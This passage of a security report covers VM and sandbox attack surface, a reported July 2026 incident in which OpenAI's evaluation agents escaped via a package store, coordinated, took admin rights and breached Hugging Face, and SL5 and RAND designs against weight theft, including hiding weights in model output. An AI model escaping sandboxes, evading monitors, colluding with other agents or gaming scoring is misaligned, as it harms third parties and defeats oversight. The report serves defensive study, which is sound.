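To the VMM, the guest's memory is one large block that a hostile program can change at any moment. Rust's guarantees depend on the compiler analyzing everything that might change a piece of data, and it cannot analyze the guest. When the guest leaves a request in shared memory with an address and a length, the VMM's programmer has to make sure that both stay within the guest's memory and that the guest has not altered them between the check and the use. A mistake there has the same effect as it would in C.

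Programmers can reduce the amount of unsafe code, though, by putting the dangerous operations in a few small modules that the rest of the VMM calls, and by leaving out devices, each of which needs some unsafe code. Someone deciding how much of a VMM to audit by hand or prove correct should count the lines of unsafe code before the total lines.

### The kernel underneath

A small VMM doesn't protect against flaws in KVM, which is part of the host's kernel. In July 2026, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* reported that a flaw nicknamed Januscape could give a guest full control of the host on both Intel and AMD processors. VirtFusion's *Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561)* describes another flaw with the same effect, and groups the two with a third under the name "The KVM Escape Trilogy". An attacker who exploits such a flaw doesn't have to break the VMM,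 and the jailer cannot stop someone who already controls the kernel that enforces its rules.

Januscape also depended on an optional feature, nested virtualization, which means running virtual machines inside virtual machines. Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* said cloud customers were not at risk if their provider did not allow it. Ubuntu suggested turning the feature off until a fixed kernel was available, but warned that this could interrupt legitimate work. Few agents need nested virtualization, so most sandbox operators could leave it off permanently.

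*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that an OpenAI model escaped from a QEMU virtual machine, even after the tester had rebuilt QEMU with only the features the test needed. The model failed to escape from Firecracker in the time it had, although it crashed the host through flaws in the Linux kernel. This was one person's experiment on one computer, and the tester thought that more time might have changed the result. It is still the most direct evidence that Firecracker's small size helps against an AI attacker. It also suggests that the weakest point is now the delay before kernel fixes reach the host. Linux's developers had already fixed all the flaws that caused the crashes, and the machine was exposed only because it had not yet received those fixes.

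Some invented numbers show how much the kernel matters. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking the VMM, a 10% chance of then getting past the jailer, and a 5% chance of having a kernel flaw that bypasses both. If these chances are independent, the attacker gets through the VMM and the jailer 1% of the time, but succeeds overall about 6% of the time because of the kernel flaw.

| Change | Overall chance of escape |
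|---|---|
| None | 6.0% |
| Halve the risk in the VMM | 5.5% |
| Halve the risk in the kernel | 3.5% |

If the VMM were as vulnerable as QEMU, shrinking it would be the first priority. Once the VMM is as small as Firecracker and has a second sandbox around it, shrinking it further gains little unless the kernel also improves. Installing kernel updates promptly and turning off features like nested virtualization both help. Replacing Linux on the host with a kernel like seL4 would also help, but it is a more drastic change.

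### What isolation costs an AI agent

Stronger isolation slows programs down, but AI agents spend much of their time waiting for a model, so most of the delay is hard to notice. *Caging the Agents* (2026) measured gVisor on agents working in healthcare and found that it added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, at most 1% of the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model took to respond.

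Reading files in sequence took about 20% to 40% longer with gVisor. This hardly mattered to the healthcare agents, since their responses didn't wait for files. It may slow coding agents more, depending on how much time they spend reading files. If an agent waits two minutes for a model and spends five seconds reading files, gVisor adds at most two seconds. If it builds a large program and spends 60 of every 100 seconds reading files, gVisor adds 12 to 24 seconds to each 100.

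Firecracker's most visible drawback is the delay in starting a virtual machine, which *Tracekit Box* puts in the low hundreds of milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds, nobody will notice the delay in a job that gets one microVM, but an agent that runs 200 commands and gets a clean microVM for each would lose 40 seconds. Operators who want that much separation can start machines in advance, and Amazon Science says that one server can create up to 150 a second.

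Firecracker also adds little memory overhead. Bunea (2026), in *Firecracker vs QEMU*, a blog post from a hosting company, puts it at less than 5 MiB per microVM, on top of what the guest uses. A thousand microVMs would therefore add about 5 GB, a small amount for a large server.

These figures come from different machines and tasks, so they cannot show whether gVisor or Firecracker is faster for a particular agent. They also do not measure the performance lost by giving up Firecracker's PCI transport, though that loss would probably be small for an agent that mostly waits for a model.

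Sandboxes can also prevent agents from doing their work. *SideKernel* (2026) tested five sandboxes for coding agents on 23 capabilities. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19 tests, and the other three passed 12. SideKernel's developers chose the tests and warn against generalising from them, and some of the sandboxes had other purposes. But if half of what an agent tries fails in a sandbox, developers will be tempted to run the agent without one, which is probably a greater risk than choosing the weaker of two good VMMs.

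### Getting rid of the VMM

Instead of a VMM, Edera uses the Xen hypervisor and a host program, written in Rust, that receives messages from the workload. The workload shares a page of memory with a privileged part of the system. It writes a request there in a fixed format and sends a signal. The host program then reads the request, carries it out and replies.

Edera's design rules out the Firecracker flaw and VENOM because it has no imitation devices for a guest to misuse. Requests in a fixed format should also be easier to check. Edera's program mostly receives a request and answers it, whereas an imitation device must go through start-up, configuration, resets and errors in the right order. CVE-2026-5747 was a failure to enforce such an order.

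The remaining parts are not obviously safer. Edera lists grant tables, which control memory sharing, and event channels, which carry signals, among the parts of its system that a workload can reach. It also names both, along with memory management, as the areas where Xen has had vulnerabilities. The design therefore moves traffic from emulated devices to parts of Xen with a record of flaws. Edera's *Rust or Bust* describes how the company rewrote Xen's control software in Rust, but the hypervisor underneath is still written in C.

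Firecracker runs a separate VMM on the host for each microVM, so an attacker who compromises one VMM still has to get past the jailer to reach other customers. Edera has no separate process for each workload, and counts this as an advantage because an attacker has no per-workload state to corrupt. But a serious flaw in a shared program could expose every workload that uses it.

Edera says a 2025 Trail of Bits audit found no high- or medium-severity vulnerabilities in the boundary between workload and host. That is a good result, but Firecracker had also passed audits before an AI model found its flaw, and by Edera's own argument a clean audit from before the AI searches should not count for much. Edera acknowledges that its product has been used far less than Firecracker.

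The best evidence for Edera's design is the series of flaws in KVM, which the company could not have cited in April. A workload on Xen cannot reach KVM, so these flaws would not affect it. It is unknown whether Xen would hold up better under an equally intensive search. A fair test would give the same model the same budget to attack both systems, each in its smallest useful configuration.

Edera is adding support for KVM because some of its customers need it. Edera says this version will require a VMM and will not offer the same security as its Xen version. But KVM works better with confidential computing than Xen does, so a company that wants that protection for its model weights may have to accept a VMM, and would then have good reason to choose a small one.

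## OpenAI's evaluation sandbox and the July 2026 breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This is the best-documented escape of its kind. They got out mainly through a service that OpenAI had connected to the sandbox so that the models could install software.

### What the sandbox was for

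OpenAI was running *ExploitGym*, which tests how well models build exploits. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, two models took part in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI never planned to release the research model and had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Such a test is meant to show what a model can do before its developer decides how to restrict it, and a model that refuses dangerous requests would score misleadingly low. OpenAI therefore turned off the classifiers that normally block such requests. It also ran the models without the instructions to stay within bounds that its coding agents receive, and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands before they run.

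*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had also not extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from the incident.

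Without these safeguards, security depended almost entirely on the sandbox. Each run had its own container without direct internet access. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI ran its own instance of Artifactory, a JFrog product, which fetched packages from public registries for the containers and kept copies. This was partly a security measure to reduce the sandbox's contact with the outside world, since the containers did not have to contact the registries themselves.

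### What the package store could do

To install software, an agent only needs a store that returns requested packages. Artifactory did far more, and agents misused many of its other functions between May and July.

| Function of Artifactory | Did agents need it to install software? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching files from outside | Only for packages that OpenAI had not stored beforehand | Agents reached the internet |
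| Letting users add content | No | Agents shared information and tools |
| Renewing access credentials through an old interface | No | Agents became administrators |
| Running plugins | No | Agents ran their own code on the server |
| Storing container images | No, though the test itself used them | Agents replaced a trusted image, but OpenAI found no sign that anything ran it |
| Processing Ruby packages | Only for work in Ruby | Agents ran code on the server and stole its signing key |

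Willison (2026), a blogger on AI and software, noted that the release notes for one patched version of Artifactory list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. A store without the unneeded functions would have lacked several of the components that failed, but it would still have been dangerous because its ability to fetch outside files was enough to get the agents online.

A flaw's severity rating can understate the harm it could do in a sandbox. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65925* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Artifactory's support for Cargo, the package format of the Rust language. A user with read access could make Artifactory send requests to unintended addresses and return the responses. The flaw scored 6.5 out of 10, or medium, but in a sandbox where Artifactory is the only route to the outside, a flaw like this can give an AI model internet access.

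### From the package store to Hugging Face

The first signs came during training, two months before the breach. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file used Artifactory to ask other agents for it. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory, and on 26 June they gained administrator rights over it. Their activity crashed it on 4 July.

OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the vulnerable routes it knew about and stopped giving new runs a shared credential. A rebuilt copy was running early on 6 July. Agents reached the internet through it less than 47 hours later, using a different flaw.

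On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines running their containers. One then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through Artifactory instead. Other agents had been online since the previous day. A stronger sandbox, such as Firecracker, would probably not have kept the models off the internet as long as they could reach Artifactory.

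On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Over the next three days, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's dataset-processing software. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It knew that an AI system was responsible but did not know whose system it was.

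OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. Agents were using a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to break out of Artifactory's container, and they also gained administrator rights over the surrounding group of machines. OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

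In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been looking for the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, gives a different motive (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The researchers also found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through Artifactory and about 700 had joined the attack.

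Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the investigation's three researchers had only six days, relied on an OpenAI model to read most of the material, and could not use the model that ran 95% of the agents. But OpenAI also says in its August summary that most of the agents already had the answers and kept going because they were worried about the scoring.

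### Three simpler designs

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that repair speed is now the leading factor in security. Fast repair helps, but OpenAI rebuilt its store within about a day of the outage, and agents took less than two days to find another way through. More flaws followed, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warns of one that, according to public reports, attackers were already exploiting by September.

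OpenAI could instead have given the models less to attack. The table compares three hypothetical designs.

| Design | Could agents share information through it? | Could they reach the internet through it? | Main cost to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, read-only set of packages | No | No | Some tasks may lack software they need |
| Separate store for each sandbox | No | Yes, if the store can fetch from outside | Thousands of stores to run and update |
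| No network at all | No | No | No live services, and nothing new to install |

With a fixed set, OpenAI would choose the packages beforehand and put the same read-only copy in every sandbox. The Stack quotes Jason Keirstead, technical head of LangGuard AI, who calls the caching proxy "entirely unnecessary" for downloading software. He suggests that agents ask people or other agents outside the sandbox to put packages in a read-only location. This would be more flexible than a fixed set but slower, and whoever handled the requests would have to read text written by the model under test.

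Choosing the packages is much like debloating a web application. OpenAI could keep only the packages that agents installed in earlier runs, but this would leave out others that a more capable model might need. The model might then fail a task it could otherwise have solved, and OpenAI would underestimate what it can do. A missing package could also cause the behaviour the design is meant to prevent, since agents first misused Artifactory when they lacked files they needed. The test would therefore need a way for a model to report a broken task and stop.

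Giving each sandbox its own store would have made the agents much less effective. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Separate stores also would not have kept every agent contained. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a route to the internet on its own. About ten would get out, and the chance that none would is less than 0.01%. Once online, those ten could leave messages for one another on public websites. With a shared store, the first agent to find a route could tell all the others.

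The most common proposal from outside experts was to remove the network. In IT Brew, a security expert named Pilling called for a test environment "completely air-gapped away from the internet". Another expert, Saxe, suggested something similar in Scientific American but admitted to not knowing the details of OpenAI's setup. In *ExploitGym*, the agent and the target program run in separate containers, so they still need a connection, but it could be a private one that leads nowhere else.

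Anthropic says that most of its cybersecurity tests run without the internet, so the drawbacks of testing offline are often acceptable. But an offline test cannot measure how well a model attacks systems that depend on live services. Someone also has to check that the network is actually disconnected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on, so they didn't need to break any software to get out of the test environment.

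For *ExploitGym*, a fixed set of packages and a private link to the target look like the best combination. Each task comes with a known flaw in a known program, so OpenAI could predict most of the tools an agent would need. Those tools would be harder to predict for a test of whether a model can attack an unfamiliar company.

### Causes that less code would not have removed

Agents began sharing information through Artifactory with a credential that OpenAI had given to many of them, so they did not need a software flaw. After OpenAI withdrew the credential in July, they could still share information with the permissions they needed to install packages. According to Wijk and colleagues, Artifactory was not explicitly designed to keep its users from communicating. A store with only a thousand lines of flawless code would have had the same problem if it let every agent save data that the others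 could read.

OpenAI also could not have removed the weaknesses on Hugging Face's side. Hugging Face users had left working credentials in public, and Hugging Face's own software had flaws that nobody knew about. According to OpenAI's July statement, the models used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. Any attacker with internet access could have found those credentials.

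OpenAI staff also saw several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the *ExploitGym* agents, and the people on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken over Artifactory with administrator rights, but the leaders handling the incident didn't realise how significant the agents' communication was. The tests resumed two days later. A smaller system might have produced clearer alerts, but in these cases staff had the information and misjudged it.

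The models' conduct is the hardest cause to address by removing software. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed through Artifactory, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join these discussions.

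OpenAI had partly trained the agents to behave this way. During training, some agents got around obstacles by tampering with the systems around them, and they were rewarded because the task counted as solved. Some agents in the July test recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and refused, but hundreds of others went ahead.

A simpler sandbox would have given these agents fewer ways to act on their habits, without changing the habits themselves. That would help a lot, but agents this persistent will test whatever remains. According to JFrog, the whole chain of events took 3 million hours of graphics processor time. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that is $6 million, or 300 times the budget of the search that found OpenBSD's 27-year-old flaw. OpenAI spent this much by accident, and few attackers would spend as much on one sandbox.

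### What OpenAI removed and what it added

OpenAI's first measures on 20 July mostly removed access or software. It blocked *ExploitGym*, initially cut off all outbound network access from the research containers, and later removed Artifactory from them completely. The longer-term plan includes both removals and additions.

| Area | Removed or reduced | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Shared services | Artifactory and other potentially vulnerable services | Stronger isolation around those that remain |
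| Network | Most outbound access, and links to a service that fetches web pages | Independent firewalls, a second layer of network isolation and detectors for intrusion and data theft |
| Sandboxes | Code running in containers alone | A virtual machine around high-risk or untrusted code |
| Access rights | Shared credentials and standing privileges | Controls that stop a service from changing its own network limits |
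| Monitoring | Nothing | Sensors on host machines, decoys, monitors of models' reasoning and tools for stopping a test quickly |
| Testing | Nothing | AI models that regularly search OpenAI's own systems for weaknesses |

The removals address the failure most directly. The virtual machines add a VMM but expose less of the host's kernel. High-risk models still have access to a cached internet service when their work requires it, and other research can sometimes use the same service to fetch live pages. The service's safety will depend on how little it can do and how well it separates its users, both of which were weaknesses in Artifactory.

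Much of the new software is for monitoring, and it can become a target too. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Monitoring also requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. A fixed set of packages would have required far less computing power and caused far less delay, although OpenAI might have needed many of the other measures anyway.

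As part of the plan, OpenAI is training its models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. If this training works, models will attack their sandboxes less often, which deleting code cannot achieve.

### Was it an ordinary failure of isolation?

Several critics think the focus on AI has obscured a familiar mistake. Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that OpenAI isolated the agents from one another but gave them all a shared component with internet access. Browser makers, by contrast, assume that attackers will eventually break their sandboxes, so they build further barriers to limit the damage. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) likewise traces the escalation to one piece of shared infrastructure with more access than it needed. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told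 IT Brew that OpenAI had perhaps been "a little sloppy".

OpenAI's timeline supports most of this. Its report also lists the long-established advice of least privilege, isolation and strong authentication among the fundamentals that still matter. Horatau argues less convincingly that the clean-up after the first compromise left behind the material that agents used to regain administrator rights on 19 July. The only signing-key theft in OpenAI's timeline happened on 13 July, a week after that clean-up. Failure to notice the second compromise seems the more likely cause.

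Researchers quoted by Axios think that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. They are partly answering a different question from Horatau. Shared services with too much access are common, and many go unexploited for years because nobody inside the boundary tries to break them. OpenAI's design error was ordinary, but AI made it much more likely to be exploited. OpenAI put more than a thousand persistent agents inside the boundary, and they found several flaws that the service's developers had missed.

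## Storing model weights: the SL5 standard and RAND's secure data centre design

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's sandbox took credentials and source code, which are small and often exist in many places. A frontier model's weights are too big to steal quickly over a slow connection, so their owner can protect them by limiting the connection's speed, even when the software behind it has flaws.

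### One very large file

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) argues for protecting the weights before anything else because they are the product of all the expensive inputs to training, including data, algorithms and computing power. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A thief avoids the training cost and can use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

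The owner cannot undo the theft either, because a copied model keeps working and cannot be cancelled like a stolen password. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing leaks of models from Meta and Mistral.

The second reason is that weights are easier to protect than most secrets. Nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers, whereas an engineer can memorise a model's architecture, which many employees need to know. Few people need to read the whole weights file. Most only need the model's answers, so a company can put the weights behind an interface that returns answers and has no command for copying the file.

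This works only if no other copies are easier to steal. According to *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, though the speaker expects this to become less common.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and used their answers to define five security levels according to the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and the table lists the attackers for the other levels.

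| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | All copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Simple interfaces to the weights, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four layers |
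| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, and eight layers |

The advice to keep software simple gets stricter with each level. At SL3, any code that handles the weights should offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". At SL4, the attack surface must be small enough for people to review all of it, often by hand. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the same in 1975. RAND also wants the most important protections at this level built into hardware rather than entrusted to software.

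RAND advises simplifying each path to the weights and then putting more barriers across it. This does not make the whole system smaller, because eight independent layers need more equipment and code than two.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. The experts disagreed more about the higher levels than the lower ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also had what RAND calls a "heated debate" about limiting how fast data can leave. Supporters thought this would be very effective and hardly affect legitimate use, and critics disputed both claims.

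### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, works with security staff from AI companies, chip makers and data centre operators. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out version 0.1 of its standard in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

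The design has two zones. The outer zone is a network where the company develops, trains and uses models internally, and it has no connection to any outside network. Inside it are weight enclaves, which contain the computers that need direct access to the most sensitive models. An enclave runs as little software as possible. Every program must pass tests and be cryptographically signed before it can run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively.

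AI agents that carry out research experiments run their code in sandboxes in the outer zone. An agent that broke out would find no internet connection, and would still have to break into an enclave to reach the weights. Thiergart and colleagues leave measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later versions, but expect most of the defences against states to help against it too.

Some of the controls replace complicated software with simple hardware, and others add complexity.

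| Control | Effect on complexity |
|---|---|
| No connection to outside networks | Removes all software that faces the internet |
| Physical limit on data leaving an enclave | Makes a simple device the last defence if software fails to detect theft |
| No wireless devices | Removes radio hardware, or at least disables it |
| Only signed programs in an enclave | Reduces the number of programs, but needs software to check signatures |
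| Two encryption devices, from different suppliers, on each link between sites | Adds a second device in case the first has a flaw |
| Screening of all incoming data | Adds complicated software that has to read hostile input |

The last row is the biggest exception. An isolated company still needs training data and other files from outside, and an attacker could plant something harmful in them. Incoming data must therefore wait in a separate staging area until automated tools have screened it, and people review whatever the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Isolating the network moves some of its complexity to the point where data enters. A mistake there could let an attacker sabotage a model, but would not by itself let them take the weights out.

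### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A thief would need 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to copy one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) out of a data centre at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second, the same transfer would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, which gives defenders far longer to notice the theft.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit. For example, an enclave's only outgoing link could have a transmitter that physically cannot send more than a million bits a second. An attacker who controlled every computer in the enclave could choose which bits to send, but could not make the transmitter faster. The limit does not depend on detecting weights or suspicious traffic, so the attacker could not get around it by disguising the data. Stealing the weights would still take 93 days even if an AI model found a thousand more flaws in the enclave's software.

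This works only if the limit is built into the device. A firewall with an adjustable speed setting would be much weaker, since an attacker who took over the firewall could change the setting.

Copying a model takes 8*S*/(*ckR*) seconds, where *S* is its size in bytes, *c* is how many times smaller the attacker can make it, *k* is the number of exits and *R* is each exit's limit in bits per second. The compression figures in the table are invented.

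| Situation | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|
| 1 terabyte, one exit at 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 terabyte, one exit at 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| The same, but the attacker compresses the weights tenfold | 9.3 days |
| The same, but the model is only 100 gigabytes | 9.3 days |
| The same, but there are ten exits | 9.3 days |
| Tenfold compression and ten exits | 22 hours |

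A thief can compress weights more heavily than their owner would, because a stolen copy can be slow to unpack and slightly worse than the original. The owner should therefore base the limit on the smallest version worth stealing, and lower it if compression improves. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies other responses, such as making the weights harder to compress and adding watermarks that could help identify a stolen copy. It also suggests limiting transfers inside the data centre. If the servers that hold the weights are physically separate from those that send finished answers to users, the link between them needs to carry only the model's own output.

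The number of exits is harder to control, because a data centre also sends out logs, maintenance data and cooling-system readings. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) discusses a similar problem with network taps, which intercept traffic so that inspectors could check whether a country is keeping to an AI agreement. The taps work only if they cover all or nearly all communication. Similarly, one forgotten maintenance link at 1 gigabit per second would reduce the 93 days to 2.2 hours. Anthropic's misconfigured tests show how easily such a mistake can happen.

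Someone could also carry the weights out by hand. Driving a one-terabyte disk across town in an hour moves data at 2.2 gigabits per second, over 2,000 times the limit in the example. This is why so much of the draft standard is about buildings and people. It requires double doors that let in one person at a time, and at least two cleared employees in any room with access to the protected systems.

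### How much useful work fits through the limit

A token of English text is about four characters, or 32 bits, so a link at 1 megabit per second can carry about 31,000 tokens per second. That is enough to serve about 600 users at once if each receives 50 tokens per second. This might be enough for a research team, but a public service writing 100,000 answers at once would need 160 megabits per second. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in 14 hours. RAND's experts may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind.

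Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the limit, which they list as an open question. They assume the model is much larger than the output people need from it, and accept that a company would need other controls if it were not. To reduce the output, they suggest that the enclave could combine results before sending them out, or send only a plan for a less capable model outside the enclave to carry out.

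Another suggestion is to remove the model's written reasoning from its answers. This would save a lot of bandwidth, but a monitor outside the enclave could no longer read the reasoning. OpenAI thinks the reasoning would have given early warning of the July breach. The monitor could run inside the enclave instead, but that would add code where the standard allows the least.

A rate limit also gives almost no protection to small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would cross the same link in about a quarter of a millisecond. Even the 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read in July would take only about eight seconds at 1,000 bytes each. A stolen key is especially dangerous if the thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a disk in transit between two enclaves. The draft standard therefore requires AI chips to keep their keys in a separate hardware store that the host computer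 cannot read.

### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

An enclave that serves a model has to let answers out, and an attacker who controls the serving software can hide data in them. A language model normally picks each token at random from several likely ones. The attacker can instead choose among those tokens so that the choices encode part of the weights, while each answer still reads normally.

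*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to detect an attacker hiding stolen weights in a model's output. The model picks each token partly at random, using a number called the seed. A separate computer with the same seed can calculate how likely the model was to produce each token, and tokens chosen by an attacker tend to look unlikely. The check has to allow some deviation because uncompromised servers also differ slightly in their calculations, so an attacker could still hide a little data.

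On the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited an attacker to less than 0.5% of the traffic, with a false positive rate of 0.01%. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a system that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the same 200-fold slowdown applied to the 1 megabit link, the theft would take about 51 years rather than 93 days.

The check adds software but reduces the amount the company has to trust. The serving software can stay fast and complicated because the checker runs separately on isolated equipment. But the checker also has to run the model, so the company needs another protected machine with a copy of the weights.

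*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that can run after every response without the chance of a false alarm growing over time. On four models, it quickly detected simulated attackers who did not know the seed. Some attackers who knew the seed and leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses, though a longer run might have detected them.

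At 0.03 bits per token, leaking one terabyte of weights would take about 270 trillion tokens, so such a slow leak is of little use for stealing a large model. Leaking the 256-bit key would take about 8,500 tokens, which is a few long answers. Checking answers, like limiting the rate, therefore protects the weights much better than it protects the keys.

Neither method prevents distillation, in which an attacker trains an imitation of the model on its ordinary answers, without needing access to the weights.

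### RAND's design for running finished models

In August 2026, RAND published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for SL5 data centres that only run fully trained models. It divides the centre into strictly separated parts, which RAND calls realms. Like seL4's isolated components, realms should limit what an attacker gains by breaking into one.

RAND's design uses data diodes, which physically let data pass in only one direction. An optical diode sends data as light through a glass fibre. OPSWAT, which sells data diodes, explains in *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode* that the light has no return path. The sending end has only a light source and the receiving end has only a sensor, so even an attacker who controls the computers at both ends cannot send data backwards through the diode.

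Diodes can contain software. SERDP-ESTCP, a US defence research programme, tested a low-cost diode with built-in processors that exchange ordinary messages with the equipment on the protected side. A flaw in that software could let an attacker alter or block data, but not reverse the direction of the physical link. A diode also does not inspect the data it carries, as OPSWAT's *Into the Breach* acknowledges, so it will deliver malicious files.

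A diode pointing inwards can deliver prompts and prevent anything from leaving by that route, but one pointing outwards can carry weights as well as answers. A centre that serves a model's answers needs data to travel both ways, so the outward route still needs a rate limit. The receiver on a one-way link also cannot request a damaged message again, as it could on an ordinary network.

RAND proposes formal verification for the components that need the highest assurance, including the protocols that control communication between realms. These protocols are good candidates because a mistake could undo the separation that the rest of the design depends on, and because their specification can be short if the realms exchange only a few kinds of message.

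RAND is also funding a test of how quickly AI can help with such proofs. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program in the Linux kernel that encrypts network connections. The code covers the handshake, in which two computers agree on keys. Verifying it by hand would take one person about two and a half months, based on Heiser's rule that effort grows with the square of code size and his figure of 11 person-years for seL4. This estimate is very rough, since cryptographic code may be harder to verify than a kernel like seL4.

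### Deciding what to leave out

The last part of RAND's approach is to include only the features the centre needs. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young appear to describe the same project in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). Their team listed the steps an AI data centre has to carry out, removed every unnecessary step and feature, and worked out what the remaining parts must never do. They repeated this until the design stopped changing.

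| Question | Decision |
|---|---|
| When must the service be available? | Only some of the time, and users can wait |
| What software and connections does it have? | Fixed software and no networking |
| What kind of design is it? | Custom-built for one purpose |
| What may people bring in? | A restricted set of physical inputs |
| How many people work there? | As few as possible |

Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose system has limited potential. Designing a system for a specific use from the start goes further than debloating a finished program, because the designers never write the unneeded code. But users who later want something new may have to wait for a new design.

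Fixed software also takes longer to repair. If someone discovers a flaw, the operators cannot download an update directly, because each change has to go through the same restricted route as everything else. This would be a serious weakness in an ordinary data centre, but in RAND's design attackers would have to get their input past the separations and then get something valuable back out. The slow repairs are acceptable only as long as those barriers work.

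RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that serves millions of people over the internet would have to give up most of its business to adopt the design.

RAND says that these centres can be built today with proven technologies, although it considered SL5 impossible in 2024. The 2024 report was mainly about models that customers reach over the internet, and RAND did not think existing products could protect a connected system from a determined state. The 2026 design has no such connection, which helps reconcile the two statements.

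RAND's claim that its design "can be built today" is harder to reconcile with the draft SL5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues write that current AI chips still lack some of the security features the standard requires, and that chip makers need years to develop new ones. The standard has to cover training and research as well as finished models, which may explain part of the difference. RAND also recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim seems to mean that the parts exist, not that anyone has shown they work together.

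### Why training is harder to protect

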